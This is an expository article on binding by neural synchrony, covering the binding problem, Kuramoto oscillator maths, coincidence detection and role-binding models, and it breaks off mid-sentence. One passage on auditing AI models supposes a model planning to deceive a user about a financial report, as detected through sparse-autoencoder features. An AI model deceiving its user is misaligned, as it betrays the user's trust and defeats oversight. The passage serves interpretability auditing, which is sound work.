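# Binding by neural synchrony and the grouping of features in AI models

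## The binding problem and the proposal that synchrony solves it

Binding by synchrony is a proposed solution to the binding problem, the question of how the brain keeps track of which features belong to which object. The idea is that neurons that code for features of the same object fire at the same moments, and at different moments from neurons that code for other objects. Theorists proposed this in the 1970s and early 1980s. Neuroscientists have argued about it since the late 1980s, when recordings from the visual cortex of cats first seemed to support it, and engineers have borrowed it for artificial neural networks.

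A feature is a property, such as red, square or moving left, that a neuron or part of an artificial network represents. Binding means representing which features belong to the same object, not just which features are present.

### What a list of features leaves out

Suppose a visual system has one neuron for each colour and one for each shape, and each neuron fires whenever its feature appears anywhere in view. When the scene contains a red square and a blue circle, the neurons for red, blue, square and circle fire. The same neurons fire when it contains a blue square and a red circle. A later stage of processing that receives only the list of active features therefore cannot tell the two scenes apart.

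The ambiguity grows quickly with the number of objects. Three objects that all differ in colour and shape allow 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 pairings for the same list, and five objects allow 120. If each object also moves in a different direction, the number of scenes that fit the list is squared, so three objects give 36.

Frank Rosenblatt, who built some of the first artificial neural networks, described a version of this problem in 1961. Christoph von der Malsburg, the theorist most closely tied to the synchrony hypothesis, retold it in a 1995 review, *Binding in Models of Perception and Brain Function*. Rosenblatt imagined a system of four neurons. One responds to a triangle anywhere, one to a square anywhere, one to any object in the upper half of the visual field and one to any object in the lower half. An output neuron meant to detect a square in the upper half fires when the "square" and "upper"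 neurons are active together. If a triangle appears above a square, all four neurons fire, so the output neuron also fires, even though the square is in the lower half.

Position is one of the ambiguous features in Rosenblatt's example, although it seems an obvious way to bind the others. Neurons early in the visual system form a map of the visual field, so "red at this spot" and "horizontal at this spot" already share a location. For this reason, Shadlen and Movshon (1999), in *Synchrony Unbound*, considered linking colour to orientation at a single place fairly tractable. They thought it much harder to link the scattered and partly hidden contours of one object. But location helps only while neurons preserve it. To recognise a square wherever it appears, a brain needs neurons that respond regardless of position. Von der Malsburg pointed out that when neurons discard position separately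 for each feature, they also lose the information about which features were together.

In the monkey brain, neurons in a region called MT code for the direction of motion, while neurons in another, V4, code for colours and fragments of shape. Regions further along the visual system code for categories and even for particular individuals. Every object therefore activates a large set of neurons across many regions, as Roelfsema (2023) described in *Solving the binding problem*. Neuroscientists call this a distributed representation, meaning a pattern across many neurons that each also take part in the patterns for other objects. The pattern is unambiguous when one object is in view, but two objects produce two superimposed patterns.

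### Illusory conjunctions

People sometimes get the pairing wrong. In 1982 the psychologists Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt briefly showed participants a few coloured letters between two digits. The participants had to report the digits first, and then the letters and their colours. Roelfsema illustrates their mistakes with someone who sees a blue T and a brown R but reports a brown T. Psychologists call this kind of error an illusory conjunction.

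A participant who saw no colour and guessed would also sometimes name the wrong letter's colour, so the experimenters needed a baseline. They compared conjunction errors, in which the reported feature came from another item, with feature errors, in which it came from nothing on display. Henderson and McClelland (2020), in *Intrusions into the shadow of attention*, calculated what guessing would produce in their version, which had four possible colours and two coloured letters. A blind guess names the right colour a quarter of the time, the other letter's colour a quarter of the time and an absent colour half of the time. Guessing alone should therefore produce one conjunction error for every two feature errors, and only conjunction errors beyond that ratio count as illusory conjunctions.

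Treisman and Schmidt found a surplus of swaps when participants had to report the digits, but not without the digit task. They took this as support for Treisman's feature integration theory, which holds that attention to a location binds the features found there. In *Illusory conjunctions*, Navon and Ehrlich (1995) objected that the conditions differed not only in attention but also in how long the display lasted, how uncertain the target's position was and how soon participants gave their report. Henderson and McClelland argued that most later demonstrations used items so close together that crowding, the tendency of neighbouring items to disrupt each other's perception, could explain the swaps. In one such experiment, the swaps persisted even when the display stayed up for fifteen seconds.

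Swaps between widely spaced letters are harder to dismiss, and Henderson and McClelland reproduced them. How often they occurred depended on whether the target letter lay right beside a digit, on the side nearer the point of gaze. The position of the letter that supplied the wrong colour hardly mattered, which is odd if features mix only inside a spotlight of attention. When participants learned only after the display that they should report the letter first, the effect shrank but did not vanish, so faulty memory cannot be the whole explanation. *Demystifying visual awareness* suggests another explanation, that identifying digits and letters together is too complex to do at once and swaps are the most natural errors to make. *The eye that binds* reports swaps above the control rate in most participants, with large differences between individuals.

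The errors are real, but their cause is disputed. They matter for the binding problem because they show that a person can correctly report a colour and a letter without correctly reporting which went with which. They don't show what maintains the link in ordinary vision, when people mostly get it right.

### A unit for every combination, or a tag

One way to remove the ambiguity is to give each combination of features its own unit, called a conjunction unit. A neuron that fires only for red squares, for example, does not fire for a blue square. The visual cortex has many neurons of roughly this kind, and Roelfsema mentions a cell that responds only to red vertical lines.

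The problem with giving each combination of features its own unit is the number of units required. Eight colours and eight shapes need 8 + 8 = 16 units if each feature has one, and 8 × 8 = 64 if each combination has one. Adding eight directions of motion raises the number of feature units to 24 and the number of conjunction units to 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. In general, *k* kinds of feature with *m* values each need *m* × *k* feature units and *m* to the power *k* conjunction units. Ten kinds with eight values each would need 80 feature units and more than a billion conjunction units, without allowing for position.

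A smaller scheme would cover only pairs, with 64 units for colour and shape, 64 for colour and motion, and 64 for shape and motion, or 192 in all. These units can show which features belong to the red square and which to the blue circle, but the scheme can fail in scenes with more objects. Suppose a scene contains a red square moving up, a red circle moving down, a blue square moving down and a blue circle moving up. If all four motions are reversed, every pair of features is still present, so the same pair units are active, even though no object in the second scene matches any object in the first.

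Besides being limited in number, conjunction units have to exist before the scenes that require them, whereas people can pick out a shape they have never seen. Roelfsema illustrates the point with a picture of a zebra. A neuron for zebras responds to many pictures of zebras, but its activity does not show which contours in this picture belong to the animal and which to the tree beside it. Von der Malsburg conceded that all neurons code for combinations of some kind, but objected that "not all combinations can be coded by neurons".

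A brain may not need to represent every combination, and some researchers doubt that vision has a binding problem at all. Scholte and de Haan (2025) argued that visual neurons tend to code jointly for features that occur together in nature, and that deep neural networks do without a separate step for integrating different types of feature. Arnold (2026) replied in *Suggestions that there is no visual binding problem ignore evidence* that they had ignored key evidence from human vision, and that artificial networks do not face the constraints of a biological system. The arithmetic above cannot settle this dispute, because it shows that dedicated units cannot cover every possible combination but not how many combinations an animal encounters that its existing units don't cover.

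The alternative to adding units is to use flexible tags. The neurons for red, blue, square and circle each carry a temporary tag in addition to their ordinary activity. Red and square share one tag, and blue and circle share another. When the colours swap, the tags change and no new neurons are needed. Sixteen feature units can then represent any of the 64 combinations of colour and shape, including ones new to the system, provided that one mechanism assigns the tags correctly and another can read them.

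Such a tag needs a channel of its own. Shadlen and Movshon put the requirement in terms of two signals from the same neuron: one for how well the stimulus suits it, the other for the group it currently belongs to. A neuron's firing rate, the number of electrical impulses or "spikes" it emits per second, conventionally carries the former. The synchrony hypothesis assigns the latter to the timing of the spikes. (A rival hypothesis, binding by rate enhancement, makes do with the rate: neurons that code for the features of one object all fire faster.)

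### Timing as the tag

According to von der Malsburg (1999), *The What and Why of Binding*, Charles Legéndy mentioned binding by synchrony in 1970 and Peter Milner in 1974, before von der Malsburg formulated it as a general principle in 1981. In his model of how the brain recognises visual shapes, Milner proposed that synchronous firing separates one figure in a scene from another.

*The Correlation Theory of Brain Function*, von der Malsburg's 1981 report, argued that conventional brain theory could describe which cells were active but could not express relations between them, such as their representing parts of the same object. He proposed that correlations in the fine timing of activity express those relations. He also proposed that these correlations rapidly switch synapses, the connections between neurons, between a conducting and a non-conducting state. On this theory, synchrony both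 labels a group of neurons and changes which neurons can influence which others for as long as the group lasts.

Work on the hypothesis often uses four terms. An oscillation is activity that rises and falls in a regular cycle. Its phase is how far it is through that cycle, measured as an angle from 0° at the start to 180° halfway through and 360° at the end. Gamma oscillations are rhythms of neural activity at roughly 30 to 80 cycles a second, so each cycle lasts about 12 to 33 milliseconds. Synchrony is the tendency of neurons to be active at the same time more often than expected by chance.

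Experimenters need to compare the number of coincidences with chance, because neurons that fire often will sometimes fire together by accident. Suppose two neurons each fire 20 times a second, independently of each other, and their spikes count as coincident if they fall within 5 milliseconds of each other. Each spike of one neuron then has a 10-millisecond window around it, in which the other neuron fires an average of 20 × 0.010 = 0.2 spikes. At 20 spikes a second, that makes about four coincidences a second by chance. An experimenter who counts four a second has therefore not found synchrony, whereas a count of eight would be twice the chance level.

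If the four neurons for the red square and the blue circle each fire once per cycle at 40 cycles a second, a cycle lasts 25 milliseconds. Under the proposal, the neurons for red and square fire together at 0, 25 and 50 milliseconds. Those for blue and circle fire half a cycle later, at 12.5, 37.5 and 62.5 milliseconds, a phase difference of 180°. For a blue square and a red circle, the neurons for square and circle swap firing times, while all four firing rates stay the same. A neuron that received these spikes and responded only to near-simultaneous input could distinguish the two scenes, which a list of features alone leaves ambiguous.

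Synchrony and oscillation are different, though discussions often conflate them. Neurons can fire together in irregular bursts without oscillating. Conversely, the neurons for red and blue in the example oscillate at the same frequency and keep a constant phase relation but never fire together. Von der Malsburg's theory needed only correlated timing. The hypothesis became associated with gamma rhythms later, because of the recordings from cats.

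Von der Malsburg was attracted to timing because it was flexible. A brain could immediately form a group of any size from neurons it already had. He also saw a drawback, since groups have to take turns within the short time a reaction allows. He guessed that the brain might use synchrony as a temporary solution in unfamiliar situations, then build the bindings that prove useful into faster, less flexible circuits, including conjunction units. Tags and conjunction units would then work together, so finding many conjunction units in the cortex would not refute binding by synchrony.

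### Features and audits in AI models

Artificial networks can run into the same ambiguity. In *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) give the example of a network that represents colour and shape separately, and so has the same activity for a red apple and a green pear as for a green apple and a red pear. They blamed the binding problem for the weak generalisation of neural networks at the time, but the ambiguity exists whether or not they were right about that.

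In current image and language models, a feature is seldom the business of a single unit. Each layer of a model produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which define a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are numbers. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction in that space: the further the activations extend along the direction for red, the more strongly the model represents red. If a model merely added up the directions of all the features present, the pairing would be lost, because a sum does not depend on the order or grouping of its terms:

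$$(\text{red} + \text{square}) + (\text{blue} + \text{circle}) = (\text{blue} + \text{square}) + (\text{red} + \text{circle})$$

A model that can answer which object is red must therefore encode more than this sum in its activations. Models sometimes assign features to the wrong objects. Roelfsema asked DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI released in 2022, for a blue zebra and a red giraffe, and got a red zebra and a blue giraffe.

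The pairing of features also matters to people who audit models, which means investigating a trained model to find out what it aims at and how it will behave. Auditors can question the model and watch what it does. They can also look inside it, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a short list of active features. Suppose the list contains deception, the user, the model itself and a financial report. The model may be planning to deceive the user about the report, but it may also have noticed that the user is trying to deceive it, or be summarising a report about a fraud that involves neither of them. These cases differ in who deceives whom about what, and they call for very different responses from the auditor. Greff and colleagues meant their notion of an object to cover abstract entities such as behaviours and goals as well as physical things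 such as fruit, so it is reasonable to extend it from coloured shapes to cases like this. It is less clear whether a tag that only marks features as belonging together would be enough to tell the cases apart, since deceiver and deceived belong to the same event.

That leaves the questions of whether the brain binds features by synchrony and whether grouping by synchrony recovers the structure an auditor needs. A negative answer to the first would not settle the second, because a grouping method can be useful in a machine even if no brain uses it.

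## What synchronised firing can and cannot signal in theory

Neurons that code for the same object must synchronise before their timing can mark them as a group. The Kuramoto model, the standard mathematical account of how rhythms synchronise, gives estimates of how closely the neurons in a group could align, how long this would take, and therefore how much information about grouping their timing could carry.

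### How oscillators lock together

The model treats a neuron, or a small population of neurons, as an oscillator that has a phase and nothing else. Lowet, Roberts and colleagues (2017), in *A quantitative theory of gamma synchronization in macaque V1*, justify this simplification for populations that affect one another only weakly, because weak influences shift the timing of a rhythm but hardly change its size. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, write the model as follows, before extending it from angles to vectors:

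$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = \omega_i + \sum_j J_{ij}\,\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$$

Here θ_i is the phase of oscillator *i*, and the left-hand side is how fast that phase advances. The natural frequency ω_i is how fast the oscillator would run alone, in radians per second. A full cycle is 2π radians, so 40 cycles a second (40 Hz) is about 251 radians per second. The coupling J_ij sets how strongly oscillator *j* acts on oscillator *i*. When J_ij is positive and the phases are less than half a cycle apart, the sine is positive and *i* speeds up if *j* is ahead, while the sine is negative and *i* slows down if *j* is behind. Both changes shrink the gap, and the pull vanishes when the phases match. A negative J_ij reverses both effects and pushes the phases apart.

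Now take two oscillators that act on each other with equal strength *J*, and let φ = θ₂ − θ₁ be the phase difference. Subtracting one oscillator's equation from the other's gives

$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt} = (\omega_2 - \omega_1) - 2J\sin\varphi$$

The factor of 2 appears because each oscillator moves towards the other. They lock when φ stops changing, which happens when

$$\sin\varphi = \frac{\omega_2 - \omega_1}{2J}$$

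A sine cannot exceed 1, so two oscillators can lock only if their natural frequencies differ by at most 2*J*.

Oscillators at 40 and 42 Hz differ by 2 × 2π, or about 12.6, radians per second. With *J* = 10 per second, 2*J* is 20, which is larger than this difference, so they lock. Sin φ is then about 0.63, which gives a phase difference of about 39°. Both now run at 41 Hz, where a cycle lasts 24.4 milliseconds, so the slower oscillator trails the faster one by 2.6 milliseconds. An angle of 141° has the same sine, but a small disturbance from it in either direction grows until the oscillators reach 39°.

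Dörfler and Bullo (2010) point out in *On the Critical Coupling for Kuramoto Oscillators* that the lag disappears only if the natural frequencies are identical. Stronger coupling shortens the lag, and with *J* = 50 the same pair would lock about half a millisecond apart. Stronger coupling also makes the pair settle faster. Near the locked state, a disturbance shrinks to about a third of its size in 64 milliseconds (two to three gamma cycles) when *J* = 10, and in about 10 milliseconds when *J* = 50. Large groups need less coupling per pair. Dörfler and Bullo proved that *n* oscillators, all coupled to one another with strength *J*, will lock from suitable starting phases if *nJ* exceeds the gap between the fastest and slowest natural frequencies.

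If the frequency gap is too wide for the coupling to lock two oscillators together, they still affect each other's timing. At 40 and 44 Hz with *J* = 10, the faster one gains a full cycle on the slower about every 413 milliseconds, instead of every 250 with no coupling, and the pair spends more of that time near one phase difference than near any other. Lowet and colleagues observed this partial locking in the primary visual cortex (V1) of two monkeys. They measured it on a scale from 0, for no preferred phase difference, to 1, for a constant one. For sites about 2.5 millimetres apart, the value was 0.32 when the average frequencies differed by 4.8 Hz and 0.51 when they differed by 2.8 Hz.

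Part of the larger difference came from the image on the screen, because gamma frequency rose with local contrast. The 2.8 Hz gap remained even when both sites received the same contrast. The effect of contrast is a difficulty for binding by synchrony, because an object in patchy light has contours of different contrast. The neurons coding for those contours would start with different frequencies even though they should share a tag.

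### How many groups fit into one cycle

A 40 Hz cycle lasts 25 milliseconds. If a downstream neuron can distinguish two groups only when they fire at least 5 milliseconds apart, about five groups fit into one cycle. Shadlen and Movshon allowed a range of 5 to 10 milliseconds, which gives two to five groups, and considered this a meagre gain. A timing tag with five possible values carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

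The limit applies to the number of groups, not their size, since a thousand neurons can share a slot as easily as two. Slower rhythms raise the limit. A 10 Hz cycle has room for twenty 5-millisecond slots, but a downstream neuron would then wait up to 100 milliseconds to receive every group.

Five slots is also more than simple repulsion between groups would produce. In the Kuramoto model, two groups with the same natural frequency and negative coupling between them settle half a cycle apart, and three settle a third of a cycle apart. Four equal groups balance when they are evenly spaced, but they also balance when two share one phase and the other two share the opposite phase. The repulsion also cancels in the paired arrangement, because the sine of both 0° and 180° is zero, and the model has no tendency to move from that arrangement to the even one. Four objects could therefore end up sharing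 only two tags. A brain that used all five slots would need some further mechanism to keep the groups apart.

### What sets the tag

Shadlen and Movshon's most basic objection was that binding by synchrony describes how a brain might signal a grouping but not how it works out which features belong together. In the Kuramoto model, for example, which oscillators end up in step depends on the couplings between them. If neurons for red have to synchronise with neurons for square in one scene and with neurons for circle in the next, the effective couplings between them have to change from scene to scene. Whatever mechanism changes those couplings must already have worked out which features belong together.

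Shadlen and Movshon's example is a tangle of overlapping arrows. At one crossing, two stretches of contour lie on the same line and have the same colour, yet belong to different arrows. Neurons in V1 each respond to a small patch of the image, so the cues available to them favour the wrong grouping. The right grouping depends on which arrow lies in front, and perhaps on knowing what arrows look like. Neurons at later stages are better placed to represent this information. Shadlen and Movshon added that damage to the parietal lobe, far from V1, can leave a person unable to see more than fragments of a scene at once.

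They then asked why later stages would send the answer back to V1 as synchrony when those stages already have it. One possible reason is that a neuron's response to a whole object does not show which contours belong to it, as with the zebra and the tree. But tagging those contours would require feedback connections that pick out particular neurons, and Shadlen and Movshon judged the known connections far too coarse.

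Wolf Singer, whose laboratory produced much of the evidence for synchrony in the cortex, explains in *Cortical Dynamics* where the couplings could come from. In his account, connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons are repeatedly active together, so the connections within an area come to store which features usually occur together. When a scene contains a familiar combination of features, the neurons that code for it excite one another and respond more strongly or more coherently.

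This mechanism can compute some groupings without a separate process to assign tags. It works best for regularities such as smooth contours and shared motion. The crossing arrows are a hard case because the usual regularity gives the wrong answer there. Something would have to override the learned connections, and the mechanism does not specify what.

### What reads the tag

Synchrony also has to affect some other neuron. The natural candidate is a coincidence detector, a neuron that fires when enough inputs arrive almost together but not when the same inputs are spread out in time. Shadlen and Movshon thought this led to a dilemma. A detector that fires only when the neurons for red and square coincide is a conjunction unit, and binding by synchrony was meant to avoid needing one for every combination. If synchrony instead only raises the activity of a general population, those neurons'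 firing rates change but don't indicate which features belong together, so the grouping is lost one step later.

Buzsáki (2010), in *Neural syntax*, agrees that a reader is essential and defines a neural group in terms of it. Spikes count as synchronous only relative to a reader, which in the simplest case is a neuron that adds up its inputs over a short time. Neurons that fire within that time and together make the reader fire form an assembly for that reader, whether or not they are connected to each other. The same spikes may form a different assembly for another reader, or none. Experimenters can therefore rule out as a tag any coincidence that no downstream neuron responds to. The dilemma remains, because a reader that responds to one particular set of inputs still resembles a conjunction unit.

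Singer answers that the brain never needs a single cell to sum up the result. A synchronous assembly at one stage can activate a corresponding assembly at the next, so the information stays spread over many neurons all the way to the motor output. This preserves the tags only if the second assembly keeps the timing of the first. Suppose the next stage has its own units for red, blue, square and circle, each firing just after its counterpart. The red and square units then fire together, the blue and circle units fire together half a cycle later, and the pairing is preserved without a unit for red squares.

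The stage that finally acts on the information can avoid the dilemma by handling one group at a time. If it accepts input only during a brief part of each cycle, it receives "red, square" on its own, which is unambiguous. A decision that depends on two objects at once would then need either a memory of the previous group or another set of tags.

Taking turns works only if the receiving neurons respond quickly enough to separate the groups. According to Buzsáki, the main excitatory neurons of the waking cortex add up inputs over roughly 10 to 30 milliseconds. If an input's effect decays exponentially with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, 61% of it remains when the next group arrives 5 milliseconds later. With a time constant of 30 milliseconds, 85% remains. Such a neuron would blend neighbouring groups in a five-slot cycle. With two groups 12.5 milliseconds apart, the figures fall to 29%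 and 66%. Inhibition could shorten the window after each group, but without this or similar help, two or three groups is a more realistic capacity than five.

### Coincidences by chance

Even a neuron fast enough to detect synchrony would have to distinguish meaningful coincidences from accidental ones. Shadlen and Movshon first considered a neuron with ten inputs, each firing 10 times a second independently of the others. In the 5 milliseconds after any one spike, an average of 0.5 further spikes arrive, and the probability of three or more further spikes is about 1.4%. The inputs produce 100 spikes a second in total, so a neuron that fires when four arrive within 5 milliseconds would fire by accident only about once a second. A burst of firing would therefore be informative. If three spikes were enough, the neuron would fire by accident nearly ten times a second.

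Cortical neurons, however, have between 3,000 and 10,000 synapses, and roughly a thousand of a neuron's immediate neighbours excite it directly. If each of these neighbours fired 10 times a second, 50 spikes would arrive every 5 milliseconds. Shadlen and Movshon concluded that in an active cortex practically every spike is synchronous with others, so a receiving neuron could not tell which spikes carry a binding tag. They accepted that coincidence detection could work where activity is sparse, but argued that a neuron with few active inputs does not need tags to choose among them.

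The conclusion that noise rules out a synchrony code is too strong for large groups. Independent inputs that average 50 spikes per window typically fluctuate by about 7, the square root of 50. Ten extra synchronous spikes would be hard to distinguish from that noise, but thirty would be about four times as large. Noise therefore sets a minimum size for a detectable group of synchronous spikes. Real inputs are partly correlated, which makes the fluctuations larger and raises the minimum.

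A narrower window would also help, since only 10 of those spikes would arrive in any one millisecond. Von der Malsburg suggested a window of about 3 milliseconds in 1981. Shadlen and Movshon replied that no biophysical evidence showed cortical neurons responding selectively at the scale of a millisecond, and that most reports of synchrony used windows of 10 to 20 milliseconds. How sharply real neurons detect coincidences is an empirical question.

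They raised a further problem about the source of synchrony. A sudden flash makes many visual neurons fire within a few milliseconds of one another, as precisely as neurons in the reported gamma rhythms. A mechanism that reads spike timing would have no obvious way to tell whether neurons fired together because they were responding to the same object or only because their stimuli appeared at the same moment. This confusion would sometimes be harmless, since things that appear or move together often do belong together, but it would matter when two unrelated objects appear at once.

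Singer sees speed as the main advantage of synchrony. Cortical neurons fire slowly, so it may take several hundred milliseconds to find out which of them are firing faster than the rest, whereas synchronous spikes drive a target neuron effectively within a very short interval. This argument is fair for a single neuron, which at 10 or 20 spikes a second produces an average of 0.25 or 0.5 spikes in 25 milliseconds, too few to distinguish the two rates reliably. It is much less persuasive for populations. A hundred neurons at those rates produce 25 or 50 spikes in the same time, and chance variation of 5 to 7 spikes would seldom hide the difference. Binding by rate enhancement could therefore be fast too, if the brain pools enough neurons.

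### Communication through coherence

Gamma rhythms may matter for a reason other than binding. In 2005 the neuroscientist Pascal Fries proposed that they control which groups of neurons can influence each other, a theory called communication through coherence. In a rhythmically active population, inhibition rises and falls during each cycle, so incoming spikes have a large effect when inhibition is low and little effect when it is high. Two rhythms are coherent when they keep a steady phase relation over time. If the relation between a sender and a receiver is right, the sender's spikes consistently arrive when the receiver can respond.

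Suppose a population of neurons in V4 receives input from two populations in V1, one responding to an apple and the other to a cup. If the V4 rhythm becomes coherent with that of the apple population, the apple's signals affect V4 and the cup's mostly do not. Attention could select an input this way without changing any connections. Lowet and colleagues cite earlier recordings in which gamma synchronisation between V1 and V4 varied with visual attention in roughly this way.

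Synchrony has a different role in each theory. In binding by synchrony, a shared phase relates features to each other. In communication through coherence, the phase relation between a sender and a receiver determines how well a message gets through, regardless of its content. Neurons bound by synchrony should fire together, whereas in communication through coherence the receiver should lag behind the sender by the time the spikes take to travel. At 40 Hz, a 5-millisecond delay requires a lag of 72°.

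The theories are compatible. If groups of neurons take turns firing, the receiver must be receptive to one group at a time, and selecting all the signals from one object would also keep them separate from those of another. But coherence between V1 and V4 could direct attention to the apple even if the neurons for its colour and its shape never fired in synchrony. Evidence that coherence helps signals pass between areas is therefore not, by itself, evidence for binding by synchrony.

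### Features that belong to two objects

If each unit in a network has a single phase, synchrony can only divide the units into groups that do not overlap, so it cannot separate two objects that share a unit. Suppose a scene contains a red square and a red triangle, and the brain has one neuron for red. That neuron must fire in step with both the square neuron and the triangle neuron, while those two stay out of step with each other. But if red has the same phase as square and as triangle, then square and triangle also have the same phase, and the two objects merge.

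The neuron for red could fire twice per cycle, once in each slot. A reader that processes the slots in turn would then receive "red, square" followed by "red, triangle", which is correct. But with a 40 Hz cycle, the neuron would fire 80 times a second instead of 40. Firing rate is supposed to indicate how well the stimulus suits the neuron, so adding a second red object would be confused with making the first one redder. The Kuramoto equation cannot describe this solution, since it gives each oscillator one phase that passes zero once per cycle.

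A brain could also keep several neurons for red and assign some to each object. Early visual areas do this automatically for objects in different places, but in areas whose neurons respond to red regardless of position, the same neurons respond to every red object. To tag five red objects, such an area would need at least five separate sets of red neurons and some way to assign an unused set to each object. Singer calls the general difficulty the superposition catastrophe, in which assemblies that are active at the same time become hard to separate, particularly if they share neurons. Singer proposes activating them in rapid alternation, but this is again subject to the limit on the number of slots.

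Parts and wholes raise a similar difficulty. A button belongs to a coat, which belongs to a person, but a single phase can mark only one level of grouping. Buzsáki describes how slower rhythms group successive gamma-length assemblies into longer sequences, like letters in a word. A two-level code could use the gamma cycle for the parts and the slower cycle for the whole. Each part would then take up time within the slower cycle, so reading the whole would take correspondingly longer.

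### Who did what to whom

Synchrony is symmetric. If one neuron fires in step with another, the second also fires in step with the first. This works for "red" and "square", which play equal parts in describing an object, but many relations have a direction. If the neurons for dog, bite and man all fire together, the pattern is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog".

Firing order, with the biter first and the bitten second, can show who bit whom only if the gaps between firings are unequal or some other signal marks where each cycle begins. Otherwise, a repeating cycle of dog, man, dog, man could equally be read as man, dog, man, dog.

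Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990), in *From simple associations to systematic reasoning*, instead described a computer model of fast, effortless inference in which each role in a relation has its own unit. The relation "give" has three, for the giver, the recipient and the thing given. To represent "John gave Mary a book", the unit for John fires in step with "giver", Mary with "recipient" and the book with "thing given", each pair at a different time. To represent Mary giving John the book, John and Mary exchange partners. Synchrony is still symmetric, and it only links each role temporarily to whoever or whatever fills it. The model can distinguish who gave from who received because "giver" and "recipient" are separate units.

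The model can also draw conclusions. A rule such as "whoever receives a thing owns it" consists of connections from "recipient" to "owner" and from "thing given" to "thing owned". A unit that receives rhythmic input fires in the same phase as that input, so one cycle after the network receives the fact about John, Mary and the book, "owner" fires in phase with Mary and "thing owned" with the book. Another rule, that owners can sell what they own, passes the same phases on to "potential seller" and "thing for sale" in the next cycle. The time this takes depends on the length of the chain of reasoning, not on the number of rules in the network.

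In this scheme a phase stands for a person or thing. By the end of the example Mary fills three roles, as recipient, owner and potential seller, but takes up only one slot. The seven links between roles and fillers take up three slots in total. Belonging to several relations at once, which caused trouble for the colour red, requires no extra slots here.

Roles become ambiguous when the same relation is used twice. Suppose that John gives Mary a book while Susan gives Tom a car. The "giver" unit would have to fire with both John and Susan, and the "recipient" unit with both Mary and Tom, so the firing would not show who gave to whom. The basic model can therefore hold only one current fact about each relation, which rules out even "Ann thinks that Bob thinks it will rain", since it uses the same relation twice. Shastri (1992), in *Neurally motivated constraints on the working memory capacity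 of a production system*, described an extension that allows about three facts per relation but requires significant extra machinery.

The psychologist John Hummel and colleagues also built models that synchronise roles with fillers. LISA, a model of analogical reasoning that Hummel published with Keith Holyoak in 1997, represents each person with many units for properties, such as "human" and "adult", some of which different people share. Each time slot belongs to one role–filler pair. For "John loves Mary", the units for John fire with those for the lover, and then the units for Mary fire with those for the beloved. Units for shared properties fire in both slots, so taking turns solves the problem of the red square and the red triangle. But someone who fills three roles now needs three slots. LISA also uses a dedicated unit to record that the two pairs belong to one statement, so it combines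 temporary tags with conjunction units. *Human-like generalization in a machine through predicate learning* (Doumas, Puebla and Martin, 2018) later presented a model that learns relations and connects this learning with neural oscillations.

How much such models can hold depends on how precisely their units synchronise. Shastri and Ajjanagadde first assumed a cycle of 10 milliseconds and pulses of 1 millisecond. That gives ten slots, or about seven after allowing for noise, which is close to a familiar psychological estimate of how many items people can keep in mind. This agreement is weak support for the model because it depends on a rhythm of 100 Hz, faster than gamma. Shastri's later paper used values from recordings in cats, with a longest cycle of 28 milliseconds and a window of 6 milliseconds within which spikes count as synchronous. Only four full windows fit into that cycle, but the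 paper's figure of about ten entities would need windows of no more than 2.8 milliseconds. *From simple associations to systematic reasoning* (1993), the journal version, also makes capacity depend on the slowest rhythm the units can sustain and on how coarse their synchrony is.

A simple calculation shows roughly how precise spike timing must be. Suppose evenly spaced slots fill a 25-millisecond cycle, spikes scatter around the centre of their slot in a bell curve, and a reader assigns each spike to the nearest slot. The last two columns give the share of spikes assigned to the wrong slot.

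| Slots in 25 ms | Spacing | Errors, 1 ms standard deviation | Errors, 2 ms standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5 ms | below 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 5 ms | 1% | 21% |
| 7 | 3.6 ms | 7% | 37% |
| 10 | 2.5 ms | 21% | 53% |

Averaging over many neurons reduces timing errors if those errors are independent, which is why Shastri and Ajjanagadde proposed replacing each unit with a group. Averaging does not help if the whole group drifts together. In the example with natural frequencies of 40 and 42 Hz, the steady lag of 2.6 milliseconds would exceed the spacing between neighbouring slots in a cycle divided into ten.

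The number of bindings that timing can keep apart grows only in proportion to its resolution. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised this limit in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), where he doubted that biological circuits could supply enough resolution for complex structures, and *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (Chuma, Otsuka and Sato, 2026) restates his argument. Two objects in view, or one act of giving, require only modest resolution, but sentences with several people and nested clauses require far more because every additional entity needs its own slot in the same few milliseconds.

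## When neurons in visual cortex synchronise

An experimenter can place an electrode beside each of two neurons and test whether they fire together more often than expected by chance, and whether they do so more when one object is in view than when two are. Such recordings in cats and monkeys have given conflicting results, partly because synchrony is easy to mistake for other things.

### Measuring synchrony

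Experimenters usually measure synchrony between spikes with a graph called a cross-correlogram. For each spike of neuron A, they note how long before or after it each spike of neuron B came, then plot how often each delay occurred. Two neurons that fire independently at steady rates give a flat graph. A peak at zero delay means the neurons tend to fire together, and a peak at 3 milliseconds means B tends to follow A by that much. Further peaks 25 milliseconds to either side mean the pair also oscillates at 40 Hz. Lima, Singer and colleagues (2009), in *Synchronization Dynamics in Response to Plaid Stimuli in Monkey V1*, therefore measured the strength of synchrony from the central peak and the strength of oscillation from the first side peak.

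A change in firing rate can look like synchrony. If the two independent neurons in the earlier example doubled their rates from 20 to 40 spikes a second, their chance coincidences would rise from four a second to sixteen. Dividing the count by the number expected from the average rates corrects for this, but only if the rates are steady. Suppose that both neurons are silent half the time and fire 40 times a second the other half, switching on and off together. Their average rates are 20 again, but their spikes coincide eight times a second on average, twice the expected number, even though the exact timing of each neuron's spikes is independent of the other's.

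A bar that sweeps across the screen can switch two neurons on and off in this way. To detect the effect, experimenters show the same stimulus many times and compare A's spikes from one showing with B's spikes from another. Coincidences caused by the stimulus remain after this shuffling, because the stimulus is the same each time. Coincidences that arise inside the brain disappear. Lima and colleagues got flat graphs after shuffling, so the stimulus had not produced their peaks. But shuffling can't detect a shared change in rate that differs from one showing to the next, such as when the animal becomes more alert. The shuffled graph is then flat too, and the experimenter may mistake a slow change in rate for precise timing.

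Many studies record the local field potential instead, the voltage around an electrode, which mainly reflects the combined input currents of the neurons nearby. The standard measure for two such signals, *x* and *y*, is their coherence at a frequency *f*:

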